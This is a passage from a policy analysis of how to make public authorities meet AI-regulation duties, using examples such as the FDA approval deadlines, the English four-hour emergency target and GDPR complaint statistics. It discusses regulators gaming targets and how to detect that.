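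An equivalent for AI could be a national audit office or ombudsman with the right to go to court. It would suit duties that are hard to express as a date or a number, such as giving firms good guidance or investigating incidents properly.

### Meeting the letter of the duty

Stronger pressure gives public bodies a stronger reason to comply in the cheapest way available.

| Design | Duties it suits | Cheapest way to comply on paper | What would expose it |
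|---|---|---|---|
| Faster fines | Appointing authorities, passing penalty rules | Give the title to an office with no new staff | A minimum number of experts |
| Central takeover | Appointing authorities, writing guidance | Name an authority just before the takeover | A takeover rule that also tests capacity |
| Company fees | Funding | Use fees to replace public money | A baseline for public funding |
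| Performance targets | Cases where firms want a decision | Rush decisions as the deadline nears | Checks on how decisions turn out |
| Staffing floor | Funding | Relabel existing employees as AI experts | Records of what staff work on |
| Enforceable time limits | Complaints | Reject complaints quickly | Published rejection rates |
| Watchdog | Guidance, quality of supervision | Write a plan in reply to each criticism | Repeat inspections |

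The American drug deadlines may have had this effect. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2008 that medicines approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, including withdrawal from the market. FDA staff disputed the data. If the finding is right, the agency met its targets partly by taking less care. The proposed agreement for 2028 to 2032 would let the agency extend a deadline once at its discretion, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). This should reduce the pressure to decide too early.

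A target can still work despite some gaming. English hospitals had to admit, transfer or discharge emergency patients within four hours, and many patients left just before the limit. The economists Gruber, Hoe and Stoye found that the target distorted medical decisions but also cut waiting times and reduced deaths among the patients it affected by about 14%.

Publishing the right figures makes gaming easier to catch. Under Article 34 of the GDPR procedure regulation, the European Data Protection Board has to publish how many complaints authorities receive, how many they reject and how long cases take. If cases get shorter while the share of complaints rejected rises, authorities are probably saving time by rejecting more complaints. Nobody has to publish comparable figures for AI authorities.
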